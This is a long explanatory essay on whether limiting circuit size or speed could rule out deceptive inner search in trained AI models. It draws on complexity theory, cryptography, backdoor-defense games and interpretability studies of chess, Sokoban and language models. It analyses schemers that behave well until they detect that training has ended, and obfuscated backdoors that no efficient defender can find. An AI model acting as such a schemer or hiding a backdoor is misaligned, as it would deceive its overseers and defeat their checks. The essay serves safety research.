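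These worst-case results show that no efficient method handles every function or data set, but a particular task might still be easy. Chip designers have good heuristics for shrinking circuits, and developers could similarly lower the size limit until training stops finding a solution. But if a heuristic finds a circuit with 900,000 gates, this proves only that the minimum is no higher. Developers would also need to prove that every deceptive circuit is larger than the limit s, and failing to find a smaller one doesn't prove this. Theorists can't yet prove strong lower bounds of this kind even for much simpler functions.

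### The link to cryptography

The best evidence that MCSP is hard is that an efficient algorithm for it would break much of cryptography. Modern encryption relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers can turn any one-way function into a pseudorandom function, which anyone with a short secret key can compute quickly. Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell its outputs from random bits.

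An algorithm for MCSP could distinguish a pseudorandom function from a truly random one. Suppose a pseudorandom function takes 20-bit inputs and, for any fixed key, has a circuit of 10,000 gates. By the counting argument behind Shannon's result, a truly random function of 20 bits almost certainly needs more than 46,000 gates. An attacker who has the complete table of outputs can therefore use the algorithm to check whether some circuit with at most 46,000 gates computes the function. If such a circuit exists, the function is almost certainly pseudorandom; otherwise, it can't be. An algorithm that overestimated the minimum by a factor of up to four would work just as well.

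So if one-way functions exist, MCSP isn't in P. The converse is harder to prove, because cryptography needs problems that are hard in typical cases, not only in the worst case. In 2020 Rahul Santhanam proved an equivalence that relies on an unproven Universality Conjecture. The conjecture is, roughly, that there is one universal way to build pseudorandom data that has short descriptions and fools every efficient attacker. If it is true, one-way functions exist exactly when MCSP, with a suitable size limit, is hard on average for algorithms that may give up but never answer wrongly.

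In the same year, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved an equivalence that needs no such conjecture, using programs instead of circuits. It concerns the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. One-way functions exist exactly when every efficient algorithm gets this length wrong for a noticeable share of strings. A preference for short, reasonably fast programs therefore leads to much the same difficulty as a preference for small circuits.

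### Would a working speed prior break encryption?

Hubinger's mentee who wrote the 2022 review of speed priors used Santhanam's result to argue that an effective speed prior might prove too much. If training with such a prior reliably produced minimal circuits, it would solve MCSP, and private-key cryptography (in which both sides share a secret key) would be impossible. According to this argument, at least one of these claims must be false:

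1. Developers can train a neural network in polynomial time.
2. They can efficiently apply a preference for small circuits that also carries over to any inner search, which the review took to require reading off the model's effective circuit size.
3. Private-key cryptography exists.
4. Applying this preference really does produce models that solve MCSP.
5. The Universality Conjecture is true.

The fifth claim can be dropped. Santhanam needs the conjecture to build one-way functions from the hardness of MCSP. The argument uses only the other direction, that cryptography breaks if MCSP is easy, which holds without the conjecture.

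The second claim combines two tasks. A size penalty only requires counting the gates in an existing circuit, which is easy. Determining whether a smaller circuit could do the same job is much harder. Developers can therefore apply the penalty without any conflict with cryptography, as long as they don't assume that training will find the smallest possible circuit.

Whether the preference carries over to an inner search also makes no difference. The review suggested that if it didn't, inner learning could allow all five claims to be true. But the learning circuit in Hubinger's argument is itself the smallest for its set of tasks, and a method that always found such circuits would solve MCSP whether or not the programs they learned were fast.

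MCSP also starts from a complete truth table, whereas training starts from examples, but the argument can be repaired to handle this mismatch. Suppose a pseudorandom function takes 256-bit inputs and has a circuit of 10,000 gates. By Frandsen and Miltersen's count, there are about 2^203,000 circuits of up to that size. If someone instead labels 300,000 different inputs at random, the chance that any of these circuits fits all the labels is less than one in 2^96,000. A training method that always found the smallest circuit for its data would therefore let us distinguish pseudorandom labels from random ones by the size of that circuit.

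The remaining claim, the fourth, requires much more than safety does. To break encryption, training would have to find small circuits for pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers design to look patternless. Developers who want a model that translates text or plans deliveries don't need it to succeed on those functions. The review raised the possibility that the problems on which the prior fails are too exotic to matter. This is probably the normal situation, since neural networks already do well on many tasks and nobody expects them to learn a good cipher from examples.

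The review's other proposed solution was that training might find circuits close to the minimum size. This doesn't help a method meant to work on every task, because finding a circuit within four times the minimum size is enough to break the pseudorandom function with 20-bit inputs. Cryptography doesn't prevent training from getting that close on ordinary tasks, but a circuit even 1% larger than a minimum of a million gates has 10,000 extra gates, enough for 39 triggers of 256 bits each.

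## Why is it hard to prove that a short computation contains no search?

A limit on the number of gates is only reassuring if somebody can prove something about the circuits within it. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that a minimal circuit never searches. Hubinger later suggested that the smallest circuit for some task might include gradient descent, which would make the conjecture false. Many small circuits presumably still do no searching, and developers would like to prove that theirs is one of them. They would need a definition of search that applies to gates, and an argument that works even for circuits nobody can understand.

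### Search as a process and search as behaviour

In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hubinger called optimization notoriously difficult to define. He and his co-authors had chosen a mechanistic definition, based on internal search. Others define it by behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for example, treats something as an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it predicts its behaviour well.

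The two approaches classify a table of stored chess moves differently, since it plays like a searching program but does not search. It may be hard to tell whether a circuit searches even when we can see all of it. A searching program usually has a loop that proposes an option, scores it and keeps it if it is the best so far, and a programmer can find that loop in the code. A circuit has no loops, so it needs gates for every option it considers. A minimal circuit shares as many of these gates as possible among the options, so there may be no set of gates that represents a single option or its score.

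An optimizer's objective is just as hard to find in a circuit as its search. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly, and Demski, in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, considers whether explicit representation might be the critical feature, whether or not the system searches. But no gate in a smallest circuit has a constant output, so no group of wires can be set aside to hold a fixed objective. For example, the smallest circuit that recognizes thirteen 0s followed by thirteen 1s contains no copy of that string, because the string only determines which gates the circuit uses. A fixed goal could likewise affect only the choice of gates. On a strict reading of the definition, such a circuit isn't an optimizer, whatever it does. That reading would make the conjecture easier to prove, but the proof would provide little assurance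 of safety.

Demski ran into a similar problem in 2020, when he distinguished trained programs that search from those that steer towards a goal by simple rules, as a thermostat does. He had assumed that a minimal circuit would store something like the compressed results of a search and never search itself. He thought this would be just as concerning, because the circuit could follow the same policy as an agent that searches. He was discussing a commenter's counterexample, and the commenter objected that its circuit simulates an agent, so the circuit searches if the agent does. Turning a search program into a circuit usually takes far fewer gates than storing all its answers, so simulation is often the more plausible design.

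Whether a particular circuit contains search doesn't in itself matter for safety, because two circuits with the same output on every input do the same harm. A proof that a circuit contains no search is therefore useful only if it also limits what the circuit can output.

Another commenter described a circuit whose input determines whether it performs a search. The circuit receives a description of a Turing machine and outputs the first 10^100 steps of that machine's run. It simulates somebody who makes plans if the described machine simulates a person, and simulates counting if the machine counts to ten. The gates are the same in both cases, and the planning comes from the input.

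### Can behaviour give a better test?

Looking for signs of a goal in what a circuit does, rather than in its inner workings, can easily find goals that aren't there. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of a program that finds the shortest tour of a list of cities by trying every tour and keeping the first of any that tie. If it tries tours through Lyon first, it will favour Lyon whenever there is a tie, as would a program with a hidden goal of getting people to visit Lyon. Almost any deterministic program has to break ties somehow, so almost any would seem to have preferences among outcomes that its users don't care about.

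Another possible sign is that a program keeps getting better at a task after training has ended, which suggests that it has learned to learn. Demski used weather forecasting to show that this is a matter of degree. A program might learn that rain always lasts exactly two days. In a less regular climate, it might learn that rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely, and its forecasts would improve after a single rainy day. If the patterns keep changing, a good forecaster has to adapt to each new one, and at some point it resembles a general learning method. But each of these programs could just be a good model of the weather, with no further program inside it. Demski thought the distinction was meaningful but very fuzzy at the boundary.

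One proposal combines behaviour and structure by defining a daemon as a circuit that does more optimization than its task needs. In one counterexample, the task is to predict an error-prone agent, and the smallest circuit that does so leaves out the errors and pursues the agent's goals better than the agent does. One commenter objected that an observer could tell the circuit from the agent by how well each achieves those goals, so the circuit would not count as a good predictor. Christiano replied that the task might only require guessing the agent's output with a high enough probability. If the output is random 5% of the time, a circuit that never reproduces the random part still passes.

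The definition also depends on how much optimization a task "needs", and both obvious ways of measuring this fail. If optimization means internal search, no finite task needs any, because a lookup table can solve it. Every chess program that looks ahead would then count as a daemon, even if it is harmless. If optimization means achieving good outcomes, a schemer that behaves perfectly in training does exactly as much of it as an honest circuit with the same outputs, so the schemer would not count as a daemon until it defects.

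One commenter suggested looking for adaptability, and thought this idea was very close to something one could formalize. A goal-directed process can pursue its goal with some success in many environments, and this flexibility presumably requires extra gates. Once the process has settled into one environment, the parts that make it flexible should have little effect on its output, so one could find and delete them. This works best for gates whose output has become constant, which a minimal circuit can't contain anyway. It doesn't work for a planner that the circuit uses on every input, or for a circuit that has to learn each task afresh, because their flexible parts never become idle.

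### Does acting like an agent require the structure of one?

These difficulties would matter less if certain behaviour required a certain structure, because one could then infer the structure from the behaviour. Scott Garrabrant, an agent foundations researcher, asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. According to LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* page, which collects later work on the question, the structure people have in mind usually involves some search procedure.

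A huge lookup table can behave like an agent without having an agent-like architecture. Garrabrant didn't accept this as a counterexample, because perhaps only an agent could have filled in the table. His longer version of the claim allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought the program to somebody's attention. A commenter asked about the Sphex wasp, which responds to the same stimulus with the same routine every time. Evolution produced this routine by searching, and Garrabrant was inclined to count evolution as agent-like.

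We would learn little about minimal circuits from a theorem that used such a broad definition. Finding the smallest circuit that solves a task is itself an enormous search, so the theorem could hold because of the search that found the circuit, even if the circuit itself does no searching.

Other possible counterexamples came up in discussion of *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth's 2022 version of the question. His version is about systems that steer far-away parts of the world. A nuclear bomb reliably produces the same end state without planning, because almost nothing withstands that much energy. A species that spreads and changes every place it colonizes also reliably affects places far from where it started, though one could say that natural selection did the planning.

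Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tried to state the question mathematically. He provisionally defines an agent as having a model of the world, a planning module and a representation of values. He proposes to run every possible policy in a wide range of environments, discard those that perform poorly, and ask how much agent structure the remaining policies must have. The environments must vary because, if they were all mazes without loops, "keep to the left wall" would always succeed. To exclude lookup tables, Altair also discards policies with long descriptions, though the limit must be long enough to allow at least one real agent. He hopes that agent structure must increase as the policies run for longer, the required performance rises and the permitted description length falls.

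He says this isn't even a conjecture yet, because most of its terms are undefined. If a version of it were true for circuit size, it would count against the idea that small circuits are safe. A limit on gates also excludes large tables, so requiring a circuit to be both small and highly capable might select for agents instead of against them.

Theorists have since proved results about one of the three parts, the model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can achieve many different goals in an environment with finitely many states, and shows how to extract the probabilities that govern the environment from the agent's choices alone. For example, if pressing a button sometimes opens a door, we could ask the agent to press it 100 times, but first to commit to one of two outcomes, "the door opens at most k times" or "the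 door opens more than k times". If a competent agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 30, the door must open about 30% of the time.

An agent that often fails still reveals a lot. Let n be the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle, and suppose it achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If the true probability of some transition is P, the error of the extracted estimate is at most

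√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5, n = 201 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.05 of the true value. An agent that is good only at goals it must meet on the next step may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends this to agents that choose partly at random, perform well only on average and don't observe everything. The proofs treat each choice as a bet. If the better side of a bet has at least a 75% chance of winning, and the agent falls short of the best possible result by 2%, it puts at most a 3% probability on the worse side. An agent that bets this well must have a memory that distinguishes pasts with clearly different futures. But Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make a distinction its goals never test. One such distinction is whether training has ended, at least as long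 as nothing in training depends on it.

None of these results establishes that the agent searches. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning. A lookup table with the same policy would contain the same world model. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an environment with n states and m possible actions in each. It proves that an observer who starts out completely ignorant of the environment gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about it by learning the best policy. With 20 states and four actions, that is 40 bits, which is also the size of a table that lists one action for each state and does no planning.

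### What it would take to prove that a circuit is too small

A more direct approach is to show that a circuit has too few gates to search. To avoid disputes about structure, one could say that a circuit searches only if it can solve some hard search problem, such as finding a timetable that satisfies many constraints. One would then have to prove that every circuit that solves this problem has more than s gates. Complexity theorists call this kind of theorem a circuit lower bound.

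Shannon's counting argument proves that almost all functions need enormous circuits, but it doesn't give an example of one. For explicit functions, meaning ones that somebody can specify, the best known lower bounds are only small multiples of the input length n. If a circuit may use any two-input gate, the bound is about 3.1n gates, which Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved in 2022. With only AND, OR and NOT gates, Carmosino and colleagues give the record as about 5n. They add that nobody can rule out that every problem in NP has linear-size circuits, meaning circuits whose size is at most some fixed multiple of n. Most theorists nevertheless believe that the hardest problems in NP need more gates than any polynomial in n.

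For an input of a million bits, a bound of 3.1n excludes circuits with fewer than about 3.1 million gates. A circuit of that size has about three gates per input bit and can do little more than read its input. If each parameter takes a hundred gates, a network with a trillion parameters has about a hundred million gates per input bit. Theorists cannot prove lower bounds close to that size for general circuits.

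The bounds are so low partly because of the usual way to prove them, gate elimination, which fixes one input bit and counts the gates this makes unnecessary. For example, if one input of an AND gate is 0, its output is always 0, so the gate can be removed. For the parity of n bits, one can always fix an input so that at least three AND or OR gates disappear, and what remains still computes parity or its opposite. Repeating this shows that parity needs at least 3(n − 1) gates, which is the number the best circuit uses. But the method counts only the few gates that disappear with each input, and Carmosino and colleagues report that it seems unlikely to prove bounds above 11n for wide classes of functions. Among the explicit functions they list, parity is the only one whose exact minimum number of gates is known.

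Even a much stronger bound would rule out only powerful searches. A circuit that picks the option with the highest eight-bit score out of four needs only a few hundred gates, and it counts as a search under the mechanistic definition. Depending on the options, even such a small search may be dangerous, for example if each option is a plan that another part of the system has prepared.

### Shallow circuits and the natural proofs barrier

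Theorists can prove much more if "short" means shallow. With two-input gates, an output at depth 5 can depend on at most 2^5, or 32, input bits. A circuit that shallow can't solve any search problem whose answer depends on more than 32 input bits.

The more interesting results allow AND and OR gates with any number of inputs, so even a shallow circuit can depend on every input bit. Parity is easy to compute with XOR gates but very hard for these shallow circuits. Suppose a circuit computes the parity of 20 bits with one layer of AND gates feeding a single OR gate, and each AND gate can use the input bits or their negations. If an AND gate ignored one of the bits, flipping that bit would change the parity but not the gate's output, so the circuit would sometimes be wrong. Each AND gate must therefore check all 20 bits, so it outputs 1 for only one string. Since 524,288 strings have an odd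 number of 1s, the circuit needs that many AND gates.

In the early 1980s, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, proved that parity needs more than polynomially many gates for any fixed number of such layers. Johan Håstad later showed that the number of gates needed grows almost exponentially. One way to prove this is to fix most of the input bits at random. A wide AND gate will almost certainly receive a 0 and become constant, a wide OR gate will almost certainly receive a 1 and become constant, and narrow gates become simple enough to merge with the next layer. After a few rounds the circuit becomes trivial, but the parity of the remaining bits still depends on all of them.

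This doesn't apply to neural networks, because they can add. An artificial neuron that adds up its inputs and responds if the total is large enough works much like a threshold gate, and 21 threshold gates in two layers can compute the parity of 20 bits. In the first layer, the kth of 20 gates outputs 1 if at least k of the bits are 1, so if j bits are 1, the first j gates output 1 and the others output 0. The gate in the second layer adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones, which gives 1 if j is odd and 0 if it is even. Nobody has ruled out that threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates can solve every problem in NP.

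In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained why the successful methods are hard to extend. Most lower-bound proofs rely on a property of functions that separates hard ones from easy ones. In the parity proof, the property is roughly that a function doesn't become constant when most of its input bits are fixed. Razborov and Rudich call a proof natural if its property meets three conditions:

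- Someone with the function's truth table can check the property in a time that is polynomial in the size of the table.
- A substantial share of all functions have the property.
- No function with a small circuit has it.

The property used in a natural proof would distinguish pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits, from random ones, just as a fast algorithm for finding minimum circuit sizes would. So if sufficiently strong pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that a function needs more than polynomially many general gates. This barrier probably also applies to threshold circuits, because circuits with a fixed number of threshold layers can compute plausible candidates for pseudorandom functions.

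A proof about search could still avoid Razborov and Rudich's barrier by using a feature that search problems have and random functions lack, since such a feature fails their second condition. But theorists have few methods of this kind for general circuits, and none has produced the bounds needed here.

### Circuits that nobody can read

The removal argument doesn't need a lower bound on how many gates a schemer requires. It is enough to show that, for any schemer, a smaller circuit can do the same task. The natural way to prove this is to give a procedure that turns a scheming circuit into the smaller one. Christiano saw that obfuscation rules out an efficient procedure.

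An obfuscator rewrites a circuit into a larger one with the same outputs but unreadable workings. The kind cryptographers study most is indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and the same outputs, no efficient method can tell which one the obfuscator started with. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2020 how to build such an obfuscator under assumptions that cryptographers consider plausible, though it is far too slow for practical use.

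Suppose a procedure could remove just one gate from any circuit that schemes. Repeating it would produce a circuit that doesn't scheme, after at most as many rounds as the original circuit has gates. If each round were efficient, the whole process would be too, and it would extract an honest solution even from an obfuscated schemer. Obfuscation is supposed to prevent such extraction.

Several readers replied that the recipe need not be efficient, since the claim is only that a smaller circuit exists. One of them added that every obfuscated circuit comes from an unobfuscated one, which is presumably no larger, so if the removal argument works for readable schemers, it seems to work for obfuscated ones too. Christiano agreed that this is why he believes the claim, but answered that obfuscation is only one example of how a circuit can be hard to read, so a proof can't treat it as a special case.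 A circuit might be just as unreadable without anyone having obfuscated it, and then there is no readable original to which the removal argument could apply.

The readers are right that a proof doesn't need an efficient procedure. The argument that a smallest circuit has no constant gates is an example. Checking whether a gate's output ever changes may require running the circuit on every possible input, which is infeasible for 256 bits, but the argument holds however complicated the circuit is. It works because "constant" has an exact meaning for every gate. Nobody has defined "the part that schemes" as exactly, so even with unlimited computation we wouldn't know what to delete.

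An existence proof would also help developers less than a recipe, because it would cover only the smallest circuit. The circuit they have is probably larger and might be unreadable.

### Defending against a hidden trigger

In 2024 the Alignment Research Center published a paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, on a simpler problem than scheming. A backdoor makes a program misbehave on a particular input, the trigger. The paper treats the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender:

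1. The attacker chooses an honest function f from some class, such as all functions that circuits of a certain size can compute.
2. The attacker receives a random input, which will be the trigger.
3. The attacker writes a program for another function f* in the class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but may differ on at most a small share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives this program and one input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger or just another random input.

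The defender doesn't know f, but if the class is efficiently learnable from random examples, the defender can label random inputs with f* and learn a function from them. These examples almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the learned function will probably agree with f on the trigger. If the learned function disagrees with f* on the input in question, the defender flags that input.

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks about one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf with an answer. Suppose the honest function and the attacker's version are both trees with at most 1,000 leaves. A random input has less than a 1% chance of reaching a leaf more than 17 questions deep. The trigger is random, so it probably reaches a shallow leaf of the honest tree. If it also reached a shallow leaf of the attacker's tree, the two trees would disagree on every input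 that reaches the same two leaves, which is at least one input in 2^34. If the attacker may change fewer inputs than that, the trigger must reach a deep leaf of the attacker's tree. The defender can therefore count the questions that tree asks and flag any input that needs more than 17.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win for any class, provided that ε, the share of changed inputs, is small enough. The threshold depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. There are at most 2^17,300 circuits with 256 inputs and up to 1,000 gates, so their VC dimension is at most 17,300. The defender wins with high probability if ε is far below one in 17,300, and a 256-bit trigger easily meets this condition. Allowing fewer gates relaxes the condition, so small circuits make this kind of defence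 easier in principle.

No efficient defender, however, can win against all polynomial-size circuits if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. This result makes Christiano's obstacle more precise. If an efficient recipe could turn any backdoored circuit into a clean one, the defender could run it and compare the two circuits on the given input. A disagreement would identify the input as the trigger, so the defender would win, which contradicts the result. Under these assumptions, then, no such recipe exists, at least if it is given only the circuit.

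All of these defences rely on the trigger in the game being random, whereas a schemer would respond to some sign that training is over, which is not a random input. The results also concern only whether f* differs from f on a particular input, so a successful defence would not show that the circuit contains no search.

### Must there be a reason?

Proving that a circuit never misbehaves might be hopeless if some circuits behave well for no reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have an explanation. In 2025, Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center set out a version of this idea for circuits, called the computational no-coincidence conjecture.

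It concerns reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. For a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, the question is whether any input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. When n = 20, 2^40 inputs end in 20 zeros. In a random circuit, each has about a 1 in 2^20 chance of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so about a million of them would be expected to do so. If none do, that is an extremely unlikely coincidence unless something about the circuit's structure explains it.

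The conjecture is that an efficient checker exists. It takes a circuit and a proposed explanation of polynomial length. For every circuit with no such input, it must accept at least one explanation, and for 99% of random circuits, it must reject them all. It can make mistakes on other circuits. If it never did, every circuit with no such input would have a short proof of that fact, which most complexity theorists think is impossible.

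If the conjecture is true, and something like it holds for other kinds of behaviour, a circuit that never produces a certain bad output has an explanation that developers could check, even if they can't read the circuit. Somebody would still have to find that explanation, and the conjecture doesn't provide a method. The checker may also miss a backdoor, because it has to reject most random circuits but may accept one carefully built to produce the bad output only on a single trigger. An accepted explanation would therefore show that the circuit's good behaviour isn't a coincidence, but wouldn't prove that it has no exceptions.

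If the conjecture is false, then for any efficient checker that rejects nearly all random circuits, some circuit has the property, yet the checker rejects every explanation of why. Developers might then have a circuit that never misbehaves but be unable to show why, however long they studied its gates.

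## What do trained networks show about search in few steps?

Nobody can yet prove that a useful circuit contains no search, but researchers can test for search inside trained networks. They have found networks that compute later moves in a game before choosing the next one. Many of these networks make each decision in a single short pass of computation, so the experiments also show how much planning fits into a shallow circuit.

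### One pass through a transformer

A transformer sends its input through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets every token draw on information from other tokens, and a second calculation then updates each token separately. One pass through the layers produces one new token and contains no loops, so the pass is a circuit, although its gates work on numbers instead of single bits.

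Adding up 1,000 numbers two at a time takes ten rounds, because each round halves how many are left. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts steps like these along the longest path through Google's Gemma 3 models. The depth is at most 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and at most 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Doubling the length of the input adds only 20 steps to the larger figure. The true depths could be lower, because some other circuit with the same outputs might be shallower.

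A fixed depth limits how many steps can build on one another. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) describes two tasks that no transformer of fixed depth can do for inputs of every length, assuming standard conjectures in complexity theory. One is tracking a state through a long series of changes, such as which cup hides a ball after many swaps. The other is graph connectivity, which means determining whether any route links two points in a network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add a third example, planning in Markov decision processes, which circuits of logarithmic depth can't do in general under similar conjectures.

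These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't establish the length at which a particular network fails. The first two tasks also become possible if the depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* explains why. Each layer corresponds to a fixed number of rounds in which many computers work in parallel and then exchange messages, and a logarithmic number of these rounds is enough to solve several graph problems.

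A network can work out whether two points in a graph are connected by joining short routes into longer ones. Once it has found which points lie within three steps of each other, it can combine those routes to cover nine steps, then 27. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle graphs in which the shortest route between any two connected points takes at most 3^L steps, which is 59,049 steps for ten layers.

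A depth limit also does little to restrict how many options a circuit can consider. A wide circuit can score 1,000 options in parallel and find the best with ten further rounds of comparison. But it can't carry out a long search in which each attempt depends on the result of the one before. So the known limits restrict how far a search can go in one pass, but they don't rule out search.

### What transformers learn about graphs

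Even if a network is deep enough to solve a search problem, training may not find the solution. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained transformers on graph connectivity and reconstructed the networks' method from their activations. With suitable training data, the networks learned to store the set of points reachable from each point and to combine these sets from layer to layer. But the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew. Larger networks did no better, and the difficulty remained when the networks could write out intermediate steps.

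Ye and colleagues trace some failures of this kind to the training data. A network learns the general algorithm if most of its training graphs are within reach of its depth. Graphs beyond that reach push the network towards a rule of thumb based on how many connections each point has. When Ye and colleagues kept the training graphs within reach, both their simplified transformer and standard ones learned the exact algorithm.

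The layout of the graph matters too. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers did well on low-dimensional grids, but worse on higher-dimensional grids and on graphs made of many separate chains. In the harder cases, training on larger graphs helped more than using a larger network, so larger graphs aren't always harder to learn from. A grid's regular layout might let a network compare two points' positions without tracing a route between them, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence of search.

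It is also debatable whether merging paths is a search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because the network works out many connections at once and never scores one route against another.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess engines traditionally examine enormous numbers of positions before they move. By 2024, some networks played very well without doing so, including one from Ruoss and colleagues that arguably approached grandmaster level. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a network at least as strong, from the engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines this network with an explicit search, but they used the network alone, which has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It takes in one position and, after a single pass through 15 layers, gives a probability for every legal move.

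Strong chess play could come from stored rules of thumb, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where such rules probably fail. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solves and a weaker network doesn't. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. They asked whether Leela's network uses that third move when it chooses the first.

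They tested this by making a small change to the position that changed the best move, then copying the activations for one square from the network's run on the altered position into its run on the original. The square where the third move lands had an unusually large effect. Copying its activations in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The square where the first move lands and the square they had altered also mattered, as expected. Among the other 61 squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

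Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting that single connection reduced the log odds by over 1.5, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18%. Cutting the component's 4,095 other connections all at once had a much smaller effect. Finally, they trained a simple probe on the network's activations, and it identified the third move with 92% accuracy in positions with a single best line. A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so the two interventions are stronger evidence.

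The choice of puzzles may exaggerate the effect. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. In the original collection, the share is 47%. Jenner and colleagues also tested for only one line of play. A network could recognize a familiar kind of sacrifice and represent its usual continuation without comparing it with alternatives, which would be look-ahead but hardly search.

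*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's turn as a move, and that it considers several possible sequences. This is closer to search, though how far the network looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

A network might look ahead without acting on what it finds, so finding a search inside a network doesn't show that the search determines what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applied Jenner and colleagues' tests to puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and concludes that the look-ahead still works on these puzzles but learned preferences override it.

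A network can also search without being deceptive. Leela's network looks ahead to play good chess moves, which is what its training rewarded.

### Plans in Sokoban and in verse

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that carries its activations over from one move to the next. They found a representation of a plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps in advance and causally affects them.

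The network's plan gets longer and better over the first few steps of a level. During those steps, the network sometimes walks in circles. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it does this to get extra computation, and that training encourages the behavior. The network is unlikely to be relying on memorized routes, because they were able to extend it to much larger puzzles than it had trained on.

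A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), explains how such plans form in terms of channels that hold a path and small sets of weights that extend it. Thomas Bush and colleagues, also in 2025, used probes to find a similar agent's internal representations of where it would walk and push boxes, then changed its behaviour by editing them. Sokoban provides some of the clearest evidence of planning inside a network, but the agent isn't limited to one shallow pass, since each move gives it another round of hidden computation.

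*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a simpler kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers studied as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began a second line, features for possible last words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They could also insert another word and get a line that led up to it. So the model chooses its words partly to reach an ending it has already represented. Two candidate words would make a very small search, though, and the first line's rhyme might activate both by association, without the model comparing the lines they would lead to.

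### Does gradient descent favour search?

In his 2022 post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov argued that training does little to favour search, by which he meant a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best. In response to the argument that training favours inner search because it is compact, he wrote that compactness matters most when computation is free. For example, one of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it is in order.

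Gradient descent instead works under a fixed limit on the network's computation. Vendrov gives the example of a network with at most 50 sequential steps and 100 million multiplications per step. Every candidate the network evaluates uses computation that could have gone into a better rule of thumb. He expected gradient descent to produce something more like a large collection of such rules.

He allowed that search may be worth the computation in some cases, such as randomized mazes, which have few regularities that rules of thumb could use. His argument also doesn't apply to networks that pursue a goal by simple feedback, as a thermostat does.

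Much of the discussion under the post was about what counts as search. John Wentworth uses the word to mean general problem-solving, which needn't involve trying many options. One commenter said people solve hard problems mainly by thinking about subproblems and analogies. Vendrov agreed, but said he wouldn't call this very search-like. On Wentworth's definition, a network could search with little computation by considering only a few well-chosen options.

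The experiments only partly support Vendrov's view. Ye and colleagues' results fit it well, because their networks learned a rule of thumb when they lacked the capacity for the full algorithm. But in chess, Vendrov guessed that the network inside AlphaZero, the engine that Leela resembles, doesn't search when it runs alone. Cruz's evidence that Leela's network considers several lines counts against this, although nobody has shown that it evaluates many candidates. Vendrov also noted that AlphaZero's network learns by imitating the results of an explicit search. The Sokoban agent had no such search to imitate, but it still learned to spend extra moves on planning. However, Sokoban may be like his mazes, since it offers few shortcuts.

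Hubinger's argument about minimal circuits assumes that search is the way to do a task that takes the least computation, which Vendrov rejects for modern tasks and networks. When a reader asked how the two views fit together, Vendrov replied that he and Hubinger were asking different questions. Hubinger wanted to know whether a penalty on computation can rule out deception completely, so one natural set of tasks that favours search would be enough for his argument. Vendrov was describing what training usually produces, so a single exception wouldn't refute him.

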